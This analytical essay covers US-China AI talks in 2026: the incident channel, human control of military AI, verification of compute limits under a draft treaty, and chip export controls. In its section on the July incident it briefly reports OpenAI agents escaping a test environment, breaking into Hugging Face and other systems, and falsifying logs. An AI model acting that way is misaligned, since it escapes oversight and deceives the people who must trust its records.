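AI became a more practical subject for the two governments in the spring of 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, partly attributes this to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that Anthropic released to a limited group. Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. They later worried that American companies could keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone and logistics networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China an incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication, although China also hopes that AI agents will help it leap ahead.

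Washington and Beijing remained suspicious of each other. When Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators, according to Asia Times, said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the talks in New York shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that they were part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Holding the AI talks within trade consultations helps because trade officials meet often and both governments want those meetings to continue. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too, and neither man commands the armed forces or cyber agencies that would have to act on many warnings.

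After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as well as a communication channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House also said the two countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for applicable technologies.

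Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that China's foreign ministry nevertheless called it an AI dialogue. The two accounts otherwise match fairly well. Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to meet again by the end of November. Xi added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls.

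The difference in terms could cause trouble in an emergency. If an American official reported an "SI incident", meaning a fault in an ordinary commercial model, a Chinese official who knew the older meaning of superintelligence might think the Americans had lost control of a machine far more capable than any human. Unofficial talks have begun to address this problem. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from a research centre in Beijing, describes expert discussions of terminology, loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

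### Shenzhen and the meeting planned for 27 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not authorize major military operations on its own. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the major achievements of the trip.

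The Chinese account is more cautious. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems. The ministry may have left out something Xi had accepted, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. Either way, Beijing has not publicly endorsed the American version and could later deny it.

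Bessent's wording is ambiguous. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the rule, whereas a rule about major operations would probably allow it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. An operation with 200 strikes would require 200 approvals under the first reading and one under the second. Neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check the other's compliance.

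The next AI dialogue was meant to deal with some of these details. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

It is unclear whether the meeting took place. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the talks had happened, been postponed or produced a decision. The governments may have good reasons to keep the discussion private, but AI companies will need to know whether the incident channel exists before they can use it.

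Another Chinese proposal, from Tsinghua CISS, is for the officials to start with misuse by criminals and other non-state groups, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would be an easier subject because it resembles a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, so reassurance may be enough.

### Judging the talks as confidence-building

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the September agreements as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the two rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues against judging them as arms control because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification.

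Lonergan's case rests on a concern that both governments have expressed about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Both governments also want the improvements AI could bring to their intelligence, targeting and command. But a measure that reduces the risk of escalation could be worth having even if the two countries compete just as hard as before.

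Mutual understanding is a fair standard for judging talks between Washington and Beijing, but a weak one unless talks can fail to meet it. Almost any polite meeting helps the participants understand each other a little better. A better test is whether one government learns something that would change how it reacts in an emergency, and learns it sooner than it otherwise would have. The name and telephone number of an official who can answer at any hour would pass that test, while a general statement that humans must control AI probably would not.

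Lonergan also notes that Beijing considers AI a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. This could complicate the incident channel, because both governments could want to report "serious incidents" but disagree about what counts as one. A Chinese list might include a foreign model that spreads political criticism in China, which American officials would regard as free speech.

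In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some practical value. The AI dialogue has obvious practical value, but its scope, "risks and benefits", is broad, and it is too early to call the talks regular given the uncertainty about the November meeting.

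### If the July incident happened again

When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face and other systems, Washington and Beijing had not yet agreed to set up a warning channel. In a similar incident now, the agents might reach computers in China.

OpenAI or one of the harmed companies would probably know first. That company would have to tell the American government, which would have to decide whether to warn Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to tell whoever ran the threatened computers. If OpenAI took 12 hours to understand what had happened, American agencies took 12 more to agree on a message, and the Chinese government took six to pass it on, the warning would take 30 hours, and AI agents can do a lot in that time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither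 government has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is also difficult to decide when to send a warning. Suppose agents escape from American tests 100 times a year, and two of those escapes threaten China. If Washington reported every escape, 98 of its 100 warnings would require no action, and Chinese officials might stop reading them carefully. If it waited until an agent had damaged a Chinese system, the warning would come too late to prevent that damage.

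Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, has proposed that the two countries agree on levels of AI risk. Nuclear regulators already use a similar international scale, which ranks nuclear events from one to seven. The following levels are invented to illustrate how a shared scale for AI could work.

| Level | What has happened | What the developer's government does |
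|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks the rules of a test but stays inside the test environment | Keeps a record at home |
| 2 | It reaches outside systems, and the developer can show that it has stopped every copy | Tells the other government in a regular report |
| 3 | The developer cannot account for every copy, or one has reached the other country | Warns the other government within hours |
| 4 | A copy has entered a power grid, a hospital or a military network | Calls at once and stays in contact |

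OpenAI might first have put the July incident at level 2. But the agents had falsified logs, so the company could not safely have used those logs to show that it had stopped every copy. A sensible rule would treat such a case as level 3 until independent records confirmed that the agents had stopped. The two governments would have to agree on this rule beforehand, because companies will usually prefer the lower level.

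Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose they had found an intrusion and thought there was a 30 percent chance that it was a deliberate American attack. If they expected Washington to send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, but also after 60 percent of attacks as a cover story, a warning should lower their estimate only to about 22 percent.

Chinese officials would have much more reason to believe a warning that helped them find and stop the agents, for example by listing the addresses the agents were using, because an attacker would rarely want to reveal that information. If they thought an attacker would reveal it only 10 percent of the time, their estimate of the chance that the warning came from an attacker should fall below 5 percent.

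If no such warning came, however, their estimate would rise to about 79 percent under the same assumptions. A channel that works well makes silence more alarming, so an accident could look like an attack if a company were slow to report it. This is a strong reason to make fast reporting mandatory for companies before relying on the channel in a crisis.

The details that make a warning credible could also help a rival. They might reveal a flaw in software that both countries use, or how an American model got past its defences. Arms inspections pose a similar problem when they reveal military secrets. Washington could reduce the risk by sharing the agents' addresses and traces of their files but not the method of attack, though this might make it harder for Chinese engineers to fix the vulnerability.

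The case is harder if the model is Chinese and anyone can download it. A developer in Hangzhou might not know that somebody in a third country was running its model, so Beijing would have nothing to report. The victim would probably learn of the attack first. The channel should therefore allow questions as well as admissions, so that Washington could ask whether Beijing recognized a model and get an answer before deciding who was responsible.

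### Will the talks survive a quarrel?

Such channels can close when relations worsen. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between senior military commanders. It also suspended meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries had signed in 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024.

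The suspension lasted only about 20 months, or roughly 6 percent of the agreement's life so far, but Beijing cut off the meetings during a dispute, when an accident was most likely to escalate. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, even though the telephone line still existed.

American officials tend to regard communication channels with Beijing as a safety measure that both sides should keep when relations are bad. Beijing has sometimes treated them as a benefit it can withdraw to show displeasure. Chinese strategists also have some reason to think that too much reassurance would make American forces bolder near China's coast. If Beijing took the same view of the AI channel, it could suspend talks during a crisis over Taiwan.

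AI warnings might be harder to give up, because a government that stopped accepting them would expose its own hospitals and power grids. But a government could punish its rival by withholding warnings while still accepting the rival's. The rival would then have to decide whether to keep sending warnings without receiving any.

Military contacts have recovered since 2024. Officials from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Later that month they met in Shanghai, reviewed the year's encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times. These unglamorous meetings between people who know the equipment are probably the best model for the AI talks. But The Korea Times reports that progress on a new memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

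The current warmth owes a great deal to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Wang Yi calls meetings between the two leaders the anchor of the relationship. When Washington tightened its chip controls in November, China's commerce ministry complained that this violated the leaders' understandings, but Beijing still extended a pause on its own export restrictions on some critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Beijing is relying on Xi's rapport with Trump to get through the dispute, and that Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027.

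This is some evidence that good personal relations can absorb a shock. But they are a poor basis for a warning system that may have to work for decades, because the congress will be over in 2027 and Trump's term ends in January 2029. The goodwill already has limits. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

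Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. They could use it to promise to keep the incident channel open even when they suspend other talks, and to assign permanent staff who test it every week. Beijing would have to give up a form of pressure it used in 2022, and Washington would have to warn China about the failures of American companies when many in Congress would rather tell it nothing.

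## Verified limits on the most advanced AI

A binding limit on frontier AI would try to stop both countries from building the most dangerous systems, whereas a warning channel would help only after an accident. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying with the limit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CBS in September that a joint "speed limit" on AI progress was a very difficult long-term goal, according to the Associated Press. Neither government is offering such a limit. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions would not change the competition for AI supremacy, as Lawder and Chiacu report.

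### Why negotiators would count chips

AI improves through more compute, better algorithms and better data, and compute is the easiest for an outsider to see. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need.

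A treaty could cap the number of calculations used to train an AI system. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Analysts measure groups of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and about two years to perform 10^24.

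The number of training operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Counting operations also doesn't account for better algorithms or for what people do with a finished model, such as running thousands of copies to design a better one.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

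The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as many. The draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. Developers would need permission only for runs above 10^22 operations. For those, they would have to submit their code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

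Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. They would use cameras inside the data centres, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so operators could install connections that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to make training practical.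 If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The research restrictions are the most unusual part of the draft. They cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many small sites. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised uses would remain legal.

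The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that handled daily work. This arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in advanced AI, but it weakens the draft's strongest check. A short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs the council's consent, so either country could block a search of its own territory, even if it were hiding a violation there. A refusal would alarm the other side, and both would still have satellites and spies.

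Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, and they suggest building up to it in stages. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or banks. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems each year and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps. The planned incident channel belongs with the early steps, but neither government has agreed to announce its training runs.

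### How long a pause could last

An agreement that works on its first day may not work two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and resume development.

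Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips to close the same gap. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance and to 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's best model has changed.

Countries must spend more on monitoring when they have less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other country catches the cheating in time, both race and the cheat gets 1 point. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because the cheat's expected score is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

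At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to provide that chance lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points. After two years, the reduction is 1.80 points because the monitors have less than half as much time to provide the same chance. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so both countries would accept the monitoring at the start but refuse it after two years. The reduction passes 1.5 points after 18.9 months, and from then on the agreement no longer holds in Gan's model.

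If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. A verified promise that the follower would match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and so more valuable.

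Gan chose the points and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The dates therefore matter only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead. The main lesson, that each side has less and less time to respond if chips pile up during a pause, is more reliable. The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by letting the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

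In the model, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would mean a loss of about 5.2 points for each country at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth. A government that believes a single violation could be fatal would find an agreement with a 32 percent chance of discovery far too weak.

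Greater fear of AI does not necessarily make an agreement easier to enforce, either. In Gan's scenario for the danger of AI itself, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating at the start would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

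Timing is another difficulty. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost could not begin. The United States therefore has a reason to negotiate while it has far more chips than China, but that is also when China has most reason to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the two countries agree in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need a much lower monitoring cost, a cap on chips or both.

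### What a limit is for and how it should end

Governments would also have to decide when to lift a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier weapons and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. These treaties include rules for how a member may leave, but none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end.

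Whether a limit works depends on what it is for. One government may fear AI that escapes human control, another may fear engineered pandemics, and a third may fear the collapse of nuclear deterrence or mass unemployment. They could all agree to the same cap on training and then disagree about whether the danger had passed.

Finke wants an exit condition to track the real risk, leave governments enough freedom that they will sign, be easy to verify, and have worked before, in that order of importance. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents would be reassuring, but mostly about the older models still in use, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.

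A technical test would track the risk better, but nobody knows how to write one. Finke describes a safety system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that produced harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

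Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit first and settling the exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

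Unlike Finke's plan, the draft treaty has no end date, and a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing that. But Finke's plan also has a weakness, because a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. The draft treaty has the reverse problem, since a government that wanted to keep the limits could block any relaxation. Which default is better depends on whether restarting too early would do more harm than restarting too late.

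### Could the United States verify Chinese compliance?

David Sacks objects that the United States could not verify whether China kept its word. He is partly right, but how far depends on how low the limit is. In the table, the times to 10^24 operations come from Scher and colleagues, and the times to 10^27 follow from them. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations | Could outsiders find the site? |
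|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Very probably, since it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually, by satellite, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Rarely, since its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's |
| 100 | 4 months | 317 years | Hardly ever, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's limit in 12 days, and satellites cannot reliably find a cluster that small. Sacks has a strong case about that limit. But two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^27. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to break it, which gives intelligence agencies far longer to notice. The higher limit is easier to check, but it allows much more powerful models.

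Secret projects make the problem worse because a cheating government would try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification? (2026)* examines the possibility of hiding data centers underwater, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

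The best reply is that secret projects need people as well as chips, and people can inform. If 50 people worked on a project and each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in time, the chance of exposure would be about 40 percent, which is more than deterrence requires in Gan's model. Rewards and asylum for informers and their families could raise that chance. The argument is more persuasive for a company than for a military programme whose staff believe they are protecting their country, and American and Chinese staff may not be equally willing to inform.

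### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Better algorithms are the most serious technical threat to a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in under three months what would now take them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have delivered almost two years of ordinary progress at once.

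A ban on such research would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number the draft treaty would let people keep without declaring them.

Scher lists 28 measures that might help, from interviews and resident auditors to software that reviews a company's code and reports only violations. Some are not ready, and others, such as lie detectors, may never be reliable. Scher's best reply to the objection is that researchers must usually test promising ideas at large scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones. There are also few people who can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would obey the law.

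Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would grow by at most about 12 percent a year instead of tripling, and negotiators could lower the limit fast enough to keep up. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but would find it much harder to track copies of an AI researcher, especially if small versions could run on ordinary computers.

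### Spying, force and delay

The draft treaty does too little to protect secrets that inspections can expose. American and Chinese inspectors would both examine the code for larger training runs, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. The best defence of these rules is that developers could use only approved techniques, so their code should contain few secrets worth stealing. That defence does not cover military data centres, where the draft allows less intrusive inspection methods. Those methods protect secrets but also make the sites the obvious place to cheat.

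New equipment might ease the conflict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the work the operator had declared. The device is still a design, and it could not detect an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that tamper-resistant controls inside the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. Inspecting chips that are switched off reveals the least, because inspectors need to confirm only that no power is reaching them.

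The technical body would have limited power, because any emergency change it made to the limits would lapse after 30 days unless both superpowers approved it. Enforcement raises a different fear, because the draft lets a single country respond to credible evidence of a violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, a military attack. It calls on other countries not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but no treaty clause could make a nuclear power accept the bombing of its data centres. The council would review the attack afterwards, although the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

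Scher and colleagues reply that the threat of force exists anyway and that written rules could restrain it. They also argue that a race would concentrate power far more dangerously, because a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. Someone who doubts either has good reason to worry more about permanent monitoring of researchers and computers, especially in countries that already watch their citizens closely.

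The last drawback is delay. People would keep today's models and could get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but they would lose whatever more general AI might have discovered. If that AI would have saved two million lives a year, a ten-year halt would lose 20 million lives. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the halt would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Scher and colleagues take a 10 percent risk seriously, so for them the halt is easily worth it. It would be much less worthwhile if it only postponed the same risk, which is why they would end it only after years of proven success in making AI safe.

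### What governments can check now

The methods differ greatly in how much cooperation they need from the country under inspection.

| Task | Can anyone do it now? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Usually, if nobody conceals them | Satellites |
| Follow new AI chips from the factory | Largely | Help from chipmakers and access to factories in China |
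| Count chips at a declared site, or confirm that they are off | Yes | Consent to inspection |
| Distinguish banned training from permitted work | Yes, with people on site and slow connections | Consent now; new hardware to do it remotely |
| Find hidden sites with 1,000 chips or fewer | Not reliably | Police searches and informers |
| Confirm that nobody is doing banned research | Not reliably | Interviews, auditors and code reviews |

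The United States could do only the first of these in China without the Chinese government's permission, so Sacks is right that it cannot verify a strict limit by itself. But he goes too far in calling verification impossible, because China's consent would be enough to make a higher limit on declared data centres largely checkable.

Beijing has shown little sign of giving that consent. Sacks told Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The draft treaty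 could run into this problem because American companies could keep running their strongest existing models, while Chinese companies could no longer train new ones to match them.

In *Trivium China Podcast's China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict the models that Chinese companies give away. Judging by its behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, she expects it would keep the details of the incident to itself. China might then have its own limit, which no other country could check.

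## Strategies that rely on strength or adaptation instead

The United States cannot verify compliance with a strict limit on AI without China's consent, which Beijing has not given. Many people therefore prefer strategies that do not require a rival's agreement. Supporters of American primacy doubt that a race has to end badly for the winner. Others accept that racing is dangerous but want to secure a lead before negotiating. Advocates of deterrence expect the fear of sabotage to restrain rivals better than an agreement would. Those who favour adaptation doubt that AI will upset the balance of power quickly.

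### Staying ahead

Advocates of primacy argue that somebody will lead in AI, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing. The Trump administration made winning the race the aim of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In June 2026 Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). In November he added that a technological lead was the best defence against Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks (Lawder and Chiacu).

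Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies regard the safety concerns of AI company leaders as exaggerated or self-serving.

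Primacy depends heavily on chips, because Washington has more control over them than over Chinese talent or ideas. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a US Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic credits export controls with protecting the democracies' large lead in compute. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial reason to favour the controls.

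American policy on chips has been inconsistent. The effort to slow China down began with the sweeping controls of October 2022, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Washington extended them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad in November 2023 and had to restate that requirement in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Between those dates, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the company's best. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology companies.

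The bureau's newest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers rented chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still use them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

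The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A company might therefore stay within the rule while renting 700 chips from each of 15 unconnected centres, or 10,500 in total. It could use them to run finished models or test ideas, but would struggle to train one large model on them.

Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who ultimately owns their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must treat a data centre's failure to provide this information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had asked Congress for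 a new law on remote access.

### How much of a lead the controls can buy

The evidence that export controls preserve the American lead is mixed. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that China had continuously narrowed the gap despite the controls. The gap has probably widened since, partly because renting chips abroad has become harder. Neither trend shows whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without them.

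A rough calculation shows how much the controls might slow China. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers. Suppose each country's compute quadruples every year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. Each country's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so having a fifth of the compute puts China about eight months behind. That is close to the gap researchers observe, though the match may be a coincidence. If tighter controls left China with a tenth as much compute as the United States, the gap would grow by just over three months.

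Three more months would matter a great deal if AI were about to speed up its own development tenfold, but very little otherwise. Chip controls also don't stop Chinese companies from learning from American models. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of sending nearly 300,000 user requests to its Claude model and presenting the answers as its own. China's commerce ministry calls American claims about such copying groundless.

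Even a real lead in AI models may not give a country power over a rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. An AI model cannot supply the minerals, factories and trained units that a drone army needs, and China is strong in manufacturing. Bauschard also notices a contradiction in the case for a lead, since people who warn that advanced AI might escape human control often assume, when they discuss China, that the AI will obey whichever state builds it.

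### China's reply

Chinese officials and scholars say that American restrictions create the threat they are meant to prevent. In Global Times, the Fudan University scholar who accused Washington of "hegemonic anxiety" describes this security dilemma over chips as a cycle in which restrictions push China to develop its own technology, and Washington treats that technology as a new threat and imposes more restrictions.

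China's behaviour partly supports this account. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, although he thinks they are probably many years behind. But China wanted to make its own advanced chips well before the controls began in October 2022. The controls made that goal more urgent, and lifting them now would probably not persuade Beijing to abandon it.

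Chinese leaders also fear American AI. KPBS reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that "certain nations and organizations" could find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks. He thought this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. A larger American lead would worsen that fear, whatever Washington intended.

China can retaliate, too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed to make missiles and drones. According to NDTV, Xi has used them to make Trump back down from three-digit tariffs and to block a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. American data centres also rely on Chinese components. If Washington tightens its controls more than Beijing will tolerate, it risks losing these supplies, so even primacy depends on an understanding with China about trade.

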